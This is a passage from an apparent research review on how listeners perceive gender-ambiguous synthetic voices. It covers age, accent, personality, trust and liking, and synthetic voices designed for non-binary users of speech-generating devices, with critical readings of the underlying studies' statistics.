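The game studies show that people readily hear an age and a gender in a voice without a picture, even when it speaks no real words. They also show that an ambiguous voice can be very appealing, as Pikachu's is. They are a much weaker basis for predicting how people would hear an assistant with an ambiguous voice.

Actors perform most game voices with strong emotion and in short bursts, whereas an assistant has to deliver information clearly, often at length. The researchers chose the characters because people already considered them kawaii, and did not ask whether listeners recognised them. Anyone who knew Pikachu may have rated the character as well as its voice. The set also lacked an ambiguous voice that sounded adult, the kind most designers of assistants want.

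Making an assistant as kawaii as possible also has a risk. Mandai and colleagues warn that cuteness may influence people without their noticing, so a company could use a cute voice to steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make.

### Do ambiguous voices sound young because children's voices do?

Children have shorter vocal tracts and higher voices than women do, so their voices do not fall between men's and women's. A gender-ambiguous voice at 155 Hz, with formants midway between typical male and female values, is far from the voice of an eight-year-old. Designers might expect such a voice to sound young, but the acoustics do not support this.

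A better explanation is that sounding like a child makes a voice's gender ambiguous. Boys and girls have similar pitch and formants before puberty, so listeners who think they are hearing a child have fewer cues to its gender and may answer "both" or disagree with one another. If so, an adult voice could sound ambiguous without seeming young.

The game voices fit this explanation fairly well. Listeners heard some of the voices as teenagers or adults, but they heard all six ambiguous voices as children or babies. Five of the ten child voices fell into a binary gender category, but for three of them (Toadette, Young Link and Toad) only 54% to 55% of listeners agreed on the gender. Nearly everyone heard the other two, Barbara and QiQi, as girls.

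The TTS voices in Mandai and colleagues' first test fit this pattern less well. Voices with a higher F0 and F1 seemed younger, but neither measure correlated significantly with ambiguity. Only the third formant did (p = 0.02), and because the team tested twelve such correlations, this result may be due to chance. The test may also have missed a real effect of F0 or F1. Raising either one moves an old man's voice towards the middle of the gender range but a young woman's away from it, so the two changes could cancel out in a single correlation.

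*Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) mentions the finding that ambiguous computer voices may also seem younger. The voices behind that finding may have been ambiguous because they sounded young, so a designer can't conclude from it that any ambiguous assistant will sound like a child.

### Valence and dominance

Listeners' judgements of a voice's personality also tend to follow patterns. Shiramizu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence*, collected 46 synthetic English voices, 17 male and 29 female, speaking five separate words. About 500 people each rated all the voices for one of 17 traits, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find which ratings rose and fell together.

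Two components accounted for 74% of the variation. The researchers called the larger one valence, roughly how well-meaning and capable a speaker seems. The other was dominance, or how forceful the speaker seems. Earlier researchers had found similar components in judgements of human faces and voices. The table gives the correlation of selected traits with each component.

| Trait | Valence | Dominance |
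|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.94 | −0.18 |
| Competent | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Caring | 0.64 | −0.59 |
| Dominant | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Aggressive | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Masculine | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Feminine | 0.09 | −0.83 |
| Old | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Voices that sounded masculine tended to sound older and more dominant than voices that sounded feminine. Masculinity, femininity and age had almost no relationship with valence. Listeners therefore did not generally find male voices more competent or female voices more trustworthy, although they found feminine voices somewhat more caring.

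Pitch explained 74% of the variation in how dominant the voices seemed, and lower voices seemed more dominant. This pattern also held among the male voices alone and among the female voices alone. Neither pitch nor formants significantly predicted valence.

In a second experiment, Shiramizu and colleagues made a lower-pitched and a higher-pitched version of each voice speaking a full sentence, with average pitches of 142 and 185 Hz, about 4.6 semitones apart. Another 160 people rated the voices for dominance, aggressiveness, trustworthiness or competence. Raising the pitch lowered dominance ratings by 0.53 points and aggressiveness ratings by 0.22. It had no significant effect on ratings of trustworthiness or competence.

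In the same experiment, female voices scored one point lower than male voices for dominance. A typical woman's voice is 8.8 semitones higher than a typical man's, nearly twice the size of the shift. If dominance falls steadily as pitch rises, the difference in pitch alone would account for about the whole gap. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a voice with a pitch midway between the two would also sound moderately dominant.

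Shiramizu and colleagues suggest that designers could use pitch to control stereotyped impressions of dominance. It is less certain that they could do so without affecting how trustworthy a voice sounds. The higher-pitched versions scored 0.20 points more for trustworthiness, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be as large as the one for dominance. The researchers also classed every voice as male or female, so the experiments do not show whether pitch affects the perceived personality of a gender-ambiguous voice in the same way.

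The age ratings suggest that designers who change a voice's pitch to make its gender ambiguous may also change how old it sounds. If a lower pitch makes a voice sound older, a woman's recording may sound older when lowered, and a man's may sound younger when raised. Researchers could easily test this by asking listeners to judge age as well as gender.

### Race, region and accent

Pitch and formants depend partly on the body, but listeners judge where someone comes from largely by pronunciation, melody and voice quality. People learn these from those around them, and TTS systems learn them from recordings. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* that speech unavoidably signals social identity, and that listeners readily assign a race and a region to synthetic voices.

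While Apple was testing four voices for its assistant Siri, people on Twitter commented that two of them had racial identities, and that one "sounded black". In *Siri, you've changed! Acoustic properties and racialized judgments of voice assistants*, Holliday (2023) asked listeners what race, age, region and personality they heard in each voice, and examined which aspects of voice quality might explain their answers. In a later talk, *Sociophonetic Variation and Human Interaction With "AI"-Based Systems*, Holliday (2024) reported that listeners make racialised judgements of voice assistants.

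Listeners may not notice an accent they think of as standard, but it still suggests a particular background, which makes it harder to call any voice neutral. Teleki and colleagues write that American and British accents dominate English speech synthesis. According to the University of Washington podcast *Ways of Knowing Episode 6 Sound Studies* (2025), Siri's only American voice at its launch in 2011 was that of a middle-aged white woman, and most assistants still sound like white women. The second claim is an impression, since the podcast does not give a count.

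Pycha and Zellou (2024) cite decades of research showing that accents affect listeners' impressions of speakers and the decisions listeners make. Experimenters who compare a gender-ambiguous voice with a male and a female one need to give all three the same accent, because a difference in accent can distort ratings of qualities such as trust.

### One word can change the persona

An assistant's words can also suggest an identity. This is especially clear in Japanese, which has many words for "I". Speakers choose among them according to gender, age, region and formality, or leave the word out. In one set of recorded conversations, speakers omitted about 85% of first-person subjects.

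In *Inter(sectional) Alia(s)*, Fujii, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) tested these words with three ChatGPT voices. They considered Juniper feminine and Ember masculine, and expected Breeze to sound neutral. They made 17 short videos in which an assistant talked about Mount Fuji, changing only the voice and the words the assistant used for itself. All 204 Japanese participants watched every video and described the assistant's gender, age and persona.

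| Self-reference | Usual association | Clearest change in what people heard |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | (baseline) |
| *Watashi* | Adults of any gender, but girls in private speech | Juniper slightly less feminine |
| "AI", used as a name | Children and young women | Juniper younger |
| *Boku* | Boys and men | Juniper younger and more ambiguous |
| *Jibun* | Men, originally soldiers | Breeze more rural |
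| *Atashi* | Women | Breeze and Ember more ambiguous |
| *Watakushi* | Formal occasions | Breeze more formal |

The sound of the voice usually mattered most. When Ember used no word for "I", 203 of the 204 participants heard it as masculine. About 90% also heard Breeze as masculine, although some Japanese websites had described it as feminine and others as masculine. Breeze's pitch is between Juniper's and Ember's, so a pitch in the middle of ChatGPT's range evidently does not make a voice ambiguous.

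A word that conflicted with the voice could still change the gender people heard. With neutral words, about 90% of participants heard Juniper as feminine. When Juniper used *boku*, only about half did, and about 30% heard a mixture of feminine and masculine. When Breeze used *atashi*, the share who heard it as masculine fell to about 70%, and about 20% heard a mixture. The effect on Ember was statistically significant but small, since over 90% of participants still heard it as masculine.

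In Mooshammer and Etzrodt's experiment with the assistant Kim, the assigned topic did not significantly affect perceived gender. A pronoun may have more influence than a topic because it describes the speaker, whereas people of any gender can talk about aeroplanes. Repetition may also have enlarged the effect in Fujii and colleagues' study. Participants heard each voice at least five times with different words, so they could easily notice what had changed and answer accordingly.

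The results also show that a voice can become more ambiguous without sounding younger, at least when the ambiguity comes from its words. *Atashi* made Breeze and Ember more ambiguous without making them seem noticeably younger. *Boku* made Juniper seem both more ambiguous and younger, but the word itself suggests a boy. In an earlier text-only study, about half of participants imagined a teenager when ChatGPT used *boku*, and about a fifth imagined a child.

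When Juniper used *boku*, seven participants described the assistant as a *boku-kko*, a character type from Japanese comics and animation in which a girl calls herself *boku*. On average, participants rated Juniper as slightly more kawaii with *boku* than with *jibun* (2.96 against 2.73 out of 5), but ratings for *boku* and the neutral words did not differ significantly.

The effects on formality and region also depended on the voice. With *watakushi*, 39 participants described Breeze as formal, compared with 10 to 17 for its other forms of self-reference. Ember seemed formal to 37 people both with *watakushi* and with no word for "I". Twelve participants imagined Breeze as a rural person when it used *jibun*, compared with two when it used no word for "I". People in the Kansai region also use *jibun* to mean "you", which may explain the association, though only 6% of participants mentioned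 it.

In 22 responses, participants applied stereotypes about sexuality to the mismatched voices, describing the assistant with terms such as "gay" or *onee*, a label for the exaggeratedly feminine speech of some queer celebrities on Japanese television. Most of these responses concerned Breeze or Ember using *atashi*, and some were discriminatory. Fujii and colleagues therefore advise designers to test the whole persona that a voice and its words suggest, including identities they did not intend.

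## Do listeners like and trust gender-ambiguous voices less?

Listeners often like gender-ambiguous voices a little less than clearly male or female ones, but it is less certain that they also trust them less. Many of the ambiguous voices in these experiments also sound robotic, which people tend to dislike in any voice.

### Early results

In *Female by Default?*, Tolmeijer, Wahdatehagh and Bernstein (2021) ran an online experiment on trust with 234 people. They used male and female assistant voices at a low and a high pitch, in two tasks. They also included the female Google voice lowered by three semitones, which they treated as ambiguous because listeners rated it "58% male and 42% female".

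In one experiment, listeners' trust in the ambiguous voice did not differ significantly from their trust in the other voices, though the experiment may have missed a small difference. Women trusted the ambiguous voice more than men did and found it friendlier and more polite. The sample included only men and women.

Torre and colleagues, whose work De Cet summarises, showed people videos of robots with stereotypically male or female bodies and jobs. Adding an ambiguous voice did not reduce trust in the robots or make them seem more uncanny. The study compared these robots with robots that lacked this voice, so it does not show whether people would have trusted a clearly male or female voice more.

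Results on liking are also mixed. According to De Cet, participants in several studies described ambiguous voices as annoying, artificial or less desirable than gendered ones. In another study, a notable number of people preferred the ambiguous voice. De Cet also cites a finding that listeners preferred natural ambiguous voices to synthetic ones, which suggests that sound quality might explain some of the negative reactions.

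### Sam, a voice made with non-binary people

The speech company CereProc built Sam with the consulting firm Accenture and announced it as the world's first non-binary synthetic voice. In a promotional video, Accenture (2021) says the developers used data from non-binary people and revised the voice in response to their feedback. The developers worked on speech patterns and intonation as well as pitch. Danielescu, Horowit-Hendler and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Creating Inclusive Voices for the 21st Century* and openly released the voice, its data and the process behind it.

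They then surveyed 1,010 people about masculine, feminine and non-binary voices. Men strongly favoured the masculine voice and women the feminine one. Non-binary people tended to favour the non-binary voice, though less strongly. They rated it much higher for trust and intelligence than the other two. Between 23% and 36% of respondents had no preference.

The survey is a reason for companies to offer a voice like Sam as an option. It is a poor argument for making Sam everyone's default, because most men and women who had a preference chose a voice of their own gender. It also can't show how people would respond to gender-ambiguous voices in general, because Sam was the only one in the comparison.

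### Six ambiguous voices compared

In *Hearing Ambiguity*, De Cet and colleagues had 222 people in the UK each judge six ambiguous voices. The listeners, recruited in February 2025, were aged 18 to 74, with equal numbers of women, men and non-binary people. The team had already measured the acoustics of four of the voices, Sam, Can_1, Can_2 and Mini, for its review. The other two, Blue and Fable, came from SpeechGen, an online text-to-speech service. Each listener heard the voices in random order, in clips of about eight seconds. In every clip, the voice introduced itself as a robot tour guide.

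After each clip, listeners rated the voice on 24 adjectives, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The researchers combined these into five scales:

- trustworthiness, from words such as "reliable" and "competent"
- appeal, from words such as "attractive" and "enjoyable"
- comfort, from words such as "warm" and "calming"
- humanlikeness, from "human-like", "natural", "machine-like" and "fake"
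- aversion, from "scary", "annoying" and "frustrating"

The table gives the average ratings. A high score for aversion is unfavourable.

| Voice | Accent | Trustworthiness | Appeal | Comfort | Humanlikeness | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | British | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.00 | 5.42 | 2.13 |
| Blue | American | 4.47 | 3.60 | 3.68 | 3.38 | 3.44 |
| Can_2 | American | 4.26 | 3.41 | 3.54 | 2.73 | 3.66 |
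| Can_1 | American | 4.10 | 2.86 | 3.19 | 2.09 | 3.94 |
| Mini | Indian | 3.93 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 2.75 | 3.92 |
| Sam | American | 3.72 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 1.84 | 4.46 |

Fable did significantly better than every other voice on every scale, and Sam came last on all five. But all six voices, including Sam, scored above the midpoint of 3 for trustworthiness, so listeners could evidently find a voice unpleasant and still think it fairly reliable. The two impressions also differed for Mini, the highest-pitched voice, which ranked third for comfort but fifth for trustworthiness.

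Ratings depended far more on which voice people heard than on who was listening. The next table shows the effect sizes as generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for. The last column covers a further part of the experiment, in which the researchers told half of each group beforehand that the voices were ambiguous.

| Scale | Voice | Listener's gender | Gender combined with being told |
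|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 21.4% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Appeal | 35.4% | Not significant | 0.7% |
| Comfort | 29.2% | Not significant | 0.9% |
| Humanlikeness | 48.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Aversion | 24.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The choice of voice accounted for about 11 times as much variation in trustworthiness as the listener's gender did. People liked Fable a great deal and Sam very little, so there is no single answer to whether people like ambiguous voices.

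### Ambiguity or poor synthesis?

The voices that sounded most human were also the ones people liked best. Across the six voices' average ratings, humanlikeness correlates with appeal at 0.99 and with trustworthiness at 0.96. Without Fable, which scored far above the others on humanlikeness and appeal, the correlations are 0.94 and 0.81. Six voices are very few for a correlation, and listeners who like a voice may also be more inclined to call it natural. Still, Sam may have scored low simply because it sounded like a machine.

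Experiments with clearly gendered voices show that listeners can like synthetic speech less for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. *The Human Takes It All* (Kühne, Fischer and Zhou, 2020) reported that people liked synthetic voices more, and found them less eerie, when they sounded more human. *Attractive synthetic voices* (Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri) played 75 Americans a short sentence in four human and four text-to-speech voices, half of them male and half female. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human voices averaged 4.28 for attractiveness and the synthetic ones 3.45. Listeners identified only 55% of the synthetic clips as computer-generated, so the gap might well be larger for a more obviously robotic voice.

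Fable's ambiguity is also doubtful. De Cet and colleagues describe all six voices as validated, but the 180 people they asked consistently heard only Sam, Can_1 and Can_2 as ambiguous. Fable's average pitch is 124 hertz, close to a typical man's 120, and many listeners may have heard it as a British man.

So the results could instead mean that people disliked the ambiguity itself. In the later experiment, the three voices that the 180 listeners had found most ambiguous averaged 2.9 for appeal, and the other three averaged 4.0. But most of this gap comes from Fable. Without it, the other two less ambiguous voices, Blue and Mini, average 3.4, the same as Can_2, one of the three most ambiguous. Can_2 and Blue differed significantly only on the humanlikeness scale.

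Accent also complicates the comparison, because Fable had the only British accent and all the listeners were in the UK. De Cet and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the accent raised Fable's scores, and some of the optional comments support this. One man liked the British voice best, "maybe because I'm British?", and a woman found the British accent the least fake. The experiment cannot separate the effects of Fable's accent, its naturalness and its probably male sound, because no other voice shared just one or two of these features.

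The experiment also included one clearly male and one clearly female voice as attention checks. In the later thesis, De Cet reports that both scored higher than most of the ambiguous voices for trust, comfort and appeal, and infers that listeners tend to prefer clearly gendered voices. Two voices are weak evidence for a general preference, especially if they also sounded more natural than Sam or Can_1.

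### One voice at two pitches

A fairer test compares two versions of the same synthetic voice, one ambiguous and one clearly gendered. *Less Explored Aspects of Disfluency* (Mohsenin, 2024) reports five experiments, most of which made this comparison, with 3,684 participants in total. The experiments also appeared in a psychology journal as *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024). Participants heard a voice describe a product, such as toothpaste, and rated how much they liked the product from 1 to 7.

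The first experiment used Apple's ready-made Siri voices. For the others, Mohsenin raised or lowered the pitch of existing text-to-speech voices by equal amounts, so both versions of a voice had been through the same kind of processing. A man's voice became more ambiguous when raised and more masculine when lowered, and a woman's became more ambiguous when lowered and more feminine when raised.

| Voices compared | Participants | Product liking, ambiguous voice | Product liking, gendered voice |
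|---|---|---|---|
| Siri's ambiguous and male voices | About 300 | 4.76 | 5.04 |
| Siri's ambiguous and female voices | About 300 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| A female voice, "Sophie", one semitone lower and higher | 207 | 5.20 | 5.40 |
| Two male and two female voices, each at two pitches | 472 | 4.36 | 4.87 |
| A male voice at two pitches | About 900 | 4.56 | 4.89 |
| The same male voice, introduced as David | About 900 | 4.42 | 4.98 |
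| Sophie, after instructions in the female version | About 300 | 5.12 | 5.35 |
| Sophie, after instructions in the ambiguous version | About 300 | 5.24 | 5.17 |

In every comparison but the last, people liked the product less when the ambiguous voice described it. Siri's ambiguous voice was slightly harder to follow than the other Siri voices, which might explain the result of the first experiment. But people found the two versions of Sophie equally easy to follow and still preferred the product the higher one described. The same pattern appeared with each of the four voices in the experiment with 472 people, so it does not depend on one badly processed recording.

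In an earlier poster, Mohsenin (2021) avoided differences in sound quality by playing the same recording to all 109 participants. Those who found the voice's gender more ambiguous liked the product less. The correlation was −0.22, so perceived ambiguity accounted for about 5% of the variation in liking. It is unclear which caused which, since people who were put off by the voice may have paid less attention to it and found its gender harder to judge.

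Mohsenin attributes the effect to "social disfluency", the unease people feel when they struggle to work out something about a speaker, in this case gender. On this account, the unease spreads to whatever the speaker is describing. People reported more difficulty judging the gender of the ambiguous voices, which statistically accounted for some or all of the difference in liking.

The experiment with the name David tested whether the problem was the difficulty of choosing a category. The name made the ambiguous voice seem less ambiguous but did not make people like the product more. Participants' answers to questions about their attitudes to LGBTQ people did not predict how much they liked the product either. However, these questions measured openly stated prejudice and could have missed attitudes that people were unwilling to report.

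Mohsenin concludes that unfamiliarity is the main cause, because the effect disappeared when people first heard 35 seconds of instructions in the ambiguous voice. But people may simply have preferred whichever voice they already knew. Those who heard the ambiguous instructions rated the ambiguous voice's product 0.12 points higher, and the female voice's product 0.18 points lower, than those who heard the female instructions. More than half of the change therefore came from lower ratings of the female voice's product. To show that exposure makes ambiguous voices in general more likeable, researchers would need to familiarise people with one such voice and test them on another.

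Because Mohsenin created ambiguity by shifting pitch, participants may also have disliked a high-pitched man or a low-pitched woman without being unsure of the speaker's gender. De Cet cites research in which women found lower-pitched male voices more attractive, and both women and men generally preferred higher-pitched female voices. Mohsenin's gendered versions shifted each voice in the preferred direction, and the ambiguous versions shifted it the other way. The lower-pitched Sophie averaged only 2.5 for ambiguity on a scale from 1 (clear) to 4 (ambiguous), so many listeners probably did hear a woman.

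These experiments make it likely that ambiguity itself, or the unusual pitch that creates it, lowers ratings somewhat. The effect is modest, about 0.2 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in most comparisons. Sam and Fable were 2.7 points apart for appeal, also on a seven-point scale. The figures aren't directly comparable, because liking a toothpaste is only an indirect sign of liking a voice, but they suggest that a developer could gain more by making an ambiguous voice sound natural than by making its gender clearer. Mohsenin did not measure trust. The closest comparison for trust is still the one by Tolmeijer and colleagues, who found no significant difference.

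### Lower ratings from non-binary listeners

In De Cet and colleagues' experiment, women and men gave the six ambiguous voices similar ratings overall. Non-binary listeners found the voices less trustworthy and less humanlike than both other groups did, and more aversive than women did. According to the paper's discussion, they also gave lower scores for appeal and comfort, but the overall differences on those two scales were not significant.

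The statistical tests probably make these group differences look more certain than they are. The 222 listeners gave 1,332 sets of ratings, six each. The researchers' published figures match an analysis that treats every set as if it came from a different person. In reality, someone who rates one voice harshly is likely to rate the others harshly too. In the experiment by Bruder and colleagues, such habits accounted for about a third (0.34) of the variation in attractiveness ratings. If the same were true here, the F statistics that compare groups of listeners would be too large by a factor of:

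1 + (6 − 1) × 0.34 = 2.7

An F statistic measures how large the differences between groups are relative to the variation within them, and here it must exceed about 3.0 to be significant. With this correction, F falls from 12.6 to 4.7 for trustworthiness and from 9.6 to 3.5 for aversion, so both differences would remain significant. For humanlikeness it falls from 7.0 to 2.6, below the threshold. The correction is rough, but it suggests that the findings on trust and aversion deserve more weight than the one on humanlikeness.

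### Did telling people about the ambiguity make things worse?

Half of the listeners in each group read beforehand that the voices were ambiguous and blended masculine and feminine characteristics. The other half read only that they would hear six voices. Describing the voices in advance, which psychologists call priming, made no significant difference across all listeners, but its effect depended on the listener's gender.

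The paper's abstract states that priming made non-binary listeners more critical, and its conclusion repeats the claim. The reported tests point the other way:

- **Trustworthiness:** non-binary listeners who had not been told about the ambiguity gave lower ratings than every other group, including non-binary listeners who had been told.
- **Aversion:** the same uninformed group gave higher ratings than the informed non-binary listeners, both groups of women and the uninformed men.
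- **Comfort:** the only significant difference was between uninformed non-binary listeners and uninformed men, who gave higher ratings.

On these figures, non-binary listeners reacted better when they knew the voices were meant to be ambiguous. Men may have reacted worse, since men who had been told this found the voices less humanlike than other men did (p = 0.04).

The paper's discussion is inconsistent. It reports the lowest trust among informed non-binary listeners, but the greatest discomfort and aversion among uninformed ones. A labelling mistake in the results could explain this, but it would have to affect several tests in the same way. Unless the raw data show such a mistake, the detailed results are a better guide than the abstract.

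The difference matters because De Cet's thesis builds on the abstract's version, suggesting that non-binary listeners distanced themselves from the word "ambiguous", perhaps because it implied that their identities were vague. This experiment gives no evidence that hearing the word lowered their ratings, though non-binary people may well object to it as a label for a voice that represents them. The description may even have helped, because they then knew that an odd-sounding voice was not a failed attempt at a man's or a woman's. Each group had only 37 people, so the effect needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

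### Why did Sam do better in the earlier survey?

De Cet was surprised by the low ratings from non-binary listeners, because Danielescu and colleagues had found that non-binary people favoured Sam. The two results need not conflict, because the studies asked different questions. Danielescu and colleagues asked people whether they preferred a masculine, a feminine or a non-binary voice. De Cet and colleagues compared how different groups of people rated ambiguous voices.

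Both results could be true of the same listeners. Suppose that non-binary people rated a male voice 2, a female voice 2 and Sam 3, while men rated the same voices 5, 4 and 4. The non-binary listeners would prefer Sam to the other two voices and still rate it lower than the men did.

The later result also combines six voices, and Sam is the only one that researchers are known to have developed with non-binary people. De Cet and colleagues' published analysis does not show whether non-binary listeners rated Sam differently from the other five voices, but they probably did not find it very appealing. Sam's average appeal rating was 2.33 across three groups of equal size, so if non-binary listeners had given it an average of 4, women and men would have had to average 1.5.

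The setting and the date may also have mattered. Danielescu and colleagues asked about a voice for an assistant, whereas the later listeners heard Sam say that it was a robot. By 2025, those listeners were probably used to more natural synthetic speech than was common when Accenture presented Sam in 2021.

De Cet and colleagues could test part of this with data they already have, because all three groups also heard the clearly male and clearly female check voices. If non-binary listeners rated those voices low too, they may like computer voices in general less than the other groups do. If they rated only the ambiguous voices low, the cause would be those voices or what non-binary listeners expected from them.

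## What do non-binary people need from a voice that speaks for them?

In the experiments described so far, people judged voices that belonged to machines, but some people use a synthetic voice as their own. A speech-generating device reads aloud what its user types or the words, symbols or pictures they select. Many are now ordinary tablets running an app. Users include people with cerebral palsy, autism or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and people who have had a stroke. Friends, colleagues and strangers come to know them by the device's voice.

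Many autistic adults who use communication apps to speak may be transgender or non-binary. *Aging Up AAC* (2024), a study of these apps, reports that many of its participants were transgender or gender nonconforming, and attributes this to a large overlap between the autistic and transgender populations.

### Male, female or child

Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, surveyed 53 people who use speech-generating devices. The survey drew 692 responses, but many seemed fraudulent or AI-written, so the researchers kept only those from people who could verify that they used a device. The eight non-binary respondents rated their satisfaction with the available voices at 2.62 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for men and women. They also rated other people's reactions to their voice lower than men and women did (2.88 against 3.93).

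Eight people are too few for precise estimates, but their written answers help explain the gap. Commercial voice libraries sort voices into male and female, and some respondents felt that neither suited them. One used a child's voice as the best option available, and put up with criticism for it. The choice makes acoustic sense because children's voices are hard to classify by gender, but it makes an adult sound like a child.

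Recording a personal voice does not work for many device users, because they have never had speech clear enough to record. One non-binary Australian tried Apple's Personal Voice, found the recordings hard to complete and thought the result sounded American. Other users do not want the device to sound like the voice their body produces.

In *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency*, Hope and colleagues asked three non-binary device users the same open questions twice, a week apart. One had chosen a voice because it was easy to understand, not because it expressed their identity. Another comment described lowering the pitch of a ready-made voice called Scott. Before the user's app allowed this, they had to use a voice that fitted worse. The participants also wanted regional accents, such as Appalachian or New England, and the ability to switch voices from moment to moment. Adding a single gender-neutral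 voice would meet only some of these needs.

### Claimed and assigned identity

In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki and colleagues distinguish avowed identity, which people claim for themselves, from ascribed identity, which others assign to them. A device user has to consider both when choosing a voice. A non-binary person might pick a low, rough voice that feels like their own, but find that strangers on the telephone take them for a man. A voice that leaves strangers unsure of the speaker's gender may feel foreign to the person using it.

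Tests of gender ambiguity measure only the identity that listeners assign to a voice. Non-binary listeners found six ambiguous voices less trustworthy than other listeners did, but they were judging the voices for a robot tour guide, and nobody asked whether they would want to use any of them as their own. Teleki and colleagues propose that three groups should evaluate a personal voice: the user, people who know the user, and strangers.

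Device users differ in how they want strangers to hear them. One participant in Hope and colleagues' survey wanted a voice that people could not immediately identify as male or female, and one of Weinberg and colleagues' respondents liked the idea of confusing people about their gender. For these two, sounding ambiguous is part of what they want to express. Teleki and colleagues write that users settle for the "least wrong" voice when none fits in every respect.

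People can also come to feel that a voice is their own by using it. A Spanish-speaking respondent told Weinberg and colleagues that a voice represented them because they had used it for more than half their life, even though its accent differed from theirs. A better match may therefore feel wrong at first, and a few minutes of listening cannot fully show whether a voice suits someone.

### How gender-expansive people speak

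One way to make a voice for non-binary people is to start from how they speak. For *Creation, Perception, and Use of Gender Expansive Synthetic Voices*, Hope (2024) recorded 16 gender-expansive speakers, most of them from the mid-Atlantic United States, reading 400 sentences each. Eight were non-binary, four transfeminine and four transmasculine. The speakers rated their gender identity from 0 to 100 on separate male, female and "other" scales, and their gender expression on three similar scales.

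The speakers' average pitch was 163 Hz, about midway between the usual male and female values, but individuals varied widely. The non-binary group averaged 169 Hz, the transmasculine group 156 and the transfeminine group 145, though these differences were not statistically significant. Neither pitch nor the frequency of their "s" sounds correlated significantly with any of the six gender scales.

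Some vowel formants correlated with how speakers rated their own gender. Those who rated their expression as more masculine tended to have a lower second formant in "o" (correlation −0.69), which suggests that they held the tongue further back. Those who scored higher on "other" identity tended to have a higher second formant in "ee" (0.69). Hope suggests that speakers may combine such cues to express several aspects of gender at once. Zimman had earlier found that some queer trans men combined a low pitch with a high-frequency "s".

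These vowel patterns need replication before designers rely on them. Hope examined 90 correlations between vowel formants and gender scales. Eleven were stronger than 0.5, but with 16 speakers, chance alone would produce about four or five that strong. Formants also depend on the size of the vocal tract, so the correlations do not show that speakers deliberately shaped their vowels.

Hope then built four synthetic voices from these recordings: one from all 16 speakers and one from each group. Forty listeners rated the voice made from transfeminine speakers the most masculine of the four and the voice made from non-binary speakers the most feminine. Pitch may explain part of this, since the transfeminine voice was also the lowest. Developers cannot tell how strangers will hear a synthetic voice just from knowing how its source speakers identify.

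A voice made entirely from non-binary speakers may not be the one that best suits a non-binary user. In Hope's case study, one non-binary device user tried eight voices, several of which combined the melody and timing of one group of speakers with the timbre of another, and rated from 0 to 100 how well each affirmed their gender. The highest score, 80, went to a voice with non-binary melody and transmasculine timbre, while the voice made entirely from non-binary speakers scored 50.

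### What binary recordings leave out

A speech model learns from the speakers in its training data which features occur together. If a developer blends a man's and a woman's speaker embeddings, most features move towards the middle together. Blending is therefore unlikely to produce a voice with a low pitch and a high-frequency "s", because that combination is not halfway between a typical man's voice and a typical woman's. Székely and Hope suspect that voices built from cisgender speakers lack cues found in gender-expansive speech.

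If a speech collection labels every recording "male" or "female", a developer has to misclassify non-binary speakers or leave them out. A system trained to choose a voice by that label has no setting other than those two, even if its recordings include a wide range of voices.

Recordings of men and women can still produce some suitable voices. In Hope and Lilley's earlier experiment, non-binary listeners always ticked "non-binary" for voices whose timbre came from 20 men and 20 women. But the range of available voices is limited, and may not include any that reflect how gender-expansive people speak.

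Few collections of gender-expansive speech are suitable for training a synthetic voice. One of them, the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus (MAGES), lacks a range of dialects, according to Hope and colleagues, so a user who wants a New England accent cannot get one from it. A larger, ongoing project in several languages has collected more than 500 voices from LGBTIQ+ people in 12 countries, according to LLYC's *Free The Voices, The First Diverse Synthetic Voice Bank*, the campaign's own announcement.

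### A palette of voices

Székely and Hope used MAGES to build a set of adjustable voices in 2024. They first polled ten non-binary device users. Nine wanted a wider range of voice genders, eight preferred voices without "male" or "female" labels, and eight wanted to improve clarity and resonance. Seven wanted control over breathiness or roughness, and seven wanted control over intonation.

The voices came from 14 speakers who had each recorded 400 sentences. For each speaker, the researchers estimated an acoustic vocal tract length from the average formant spacing, using a rearranged form of the tube formula:

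L = c / (2 × ΔF)

Here ΔF is the formant spacing and c is the speed of sound, which they took as 34,000 centimetres per second. For example, a spacing of 1,100 Hz gives 34,000 / 2,200, or 15.5 centimetres. The calculated length reflects habits of speaking as well as anatomy. It ranged from 14.0 to 17.3 centimetres across the 14 speakers. By the same formula, the average spacings that Cartei and colleagues measured would give 14.4 centimetres for women and 16.6 for men.

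The researchers then reduced each speaker's embedding to nine numbers. They separated out the part that vocal tract length could predict and applied principal component analysis to the rest. They kept eight dimensions, which captured 43% of the variation among the embeddings, and used vocal tract length as the ninth. Finally, they took the network behind Székely's earlier gender-ambiguous voice, removed its speaker embedding and continued training it on the new recordings. The network had already learned to turn text into speech, so a fairly small set of recordings was enough to teach it new voices.

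A user can start from any of the 14 voices and adjust each of the nine dimensions separately. No dimension runs from "male" to "female". The researchers call the dimensions gender-independent, although one of them, vocal tract length, is among the main cues listeners use to judge gender.

Three non-binary device users tried the system. Each listened to all 14 voices, picked three, and explored grids of samples that varied in vocal tract length and one other dimension. The researchers left the dimensions unlabelled so users could decide what they heard. All three associated one dimension with breathiness and another with a gravelly or hoarse quality, and one user associated a third with "queerness". All three wanted voices modelled on gender-expansive speakers, and two wanted the adjustable controls on their own devices. One of them already had pitch shifting and said it was not enough. Another,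 who was hard of hearing, found so many subtly different voices overwhelming.

The trial shows that the controls can be useful, but it covered only the users' own reactions, not how strangers would hear the voices. The researchers checked sound quality with a program that predicts listeners' ratings, and such programs can be misleading for gender-expansive voices.

### No single voice suited everyone

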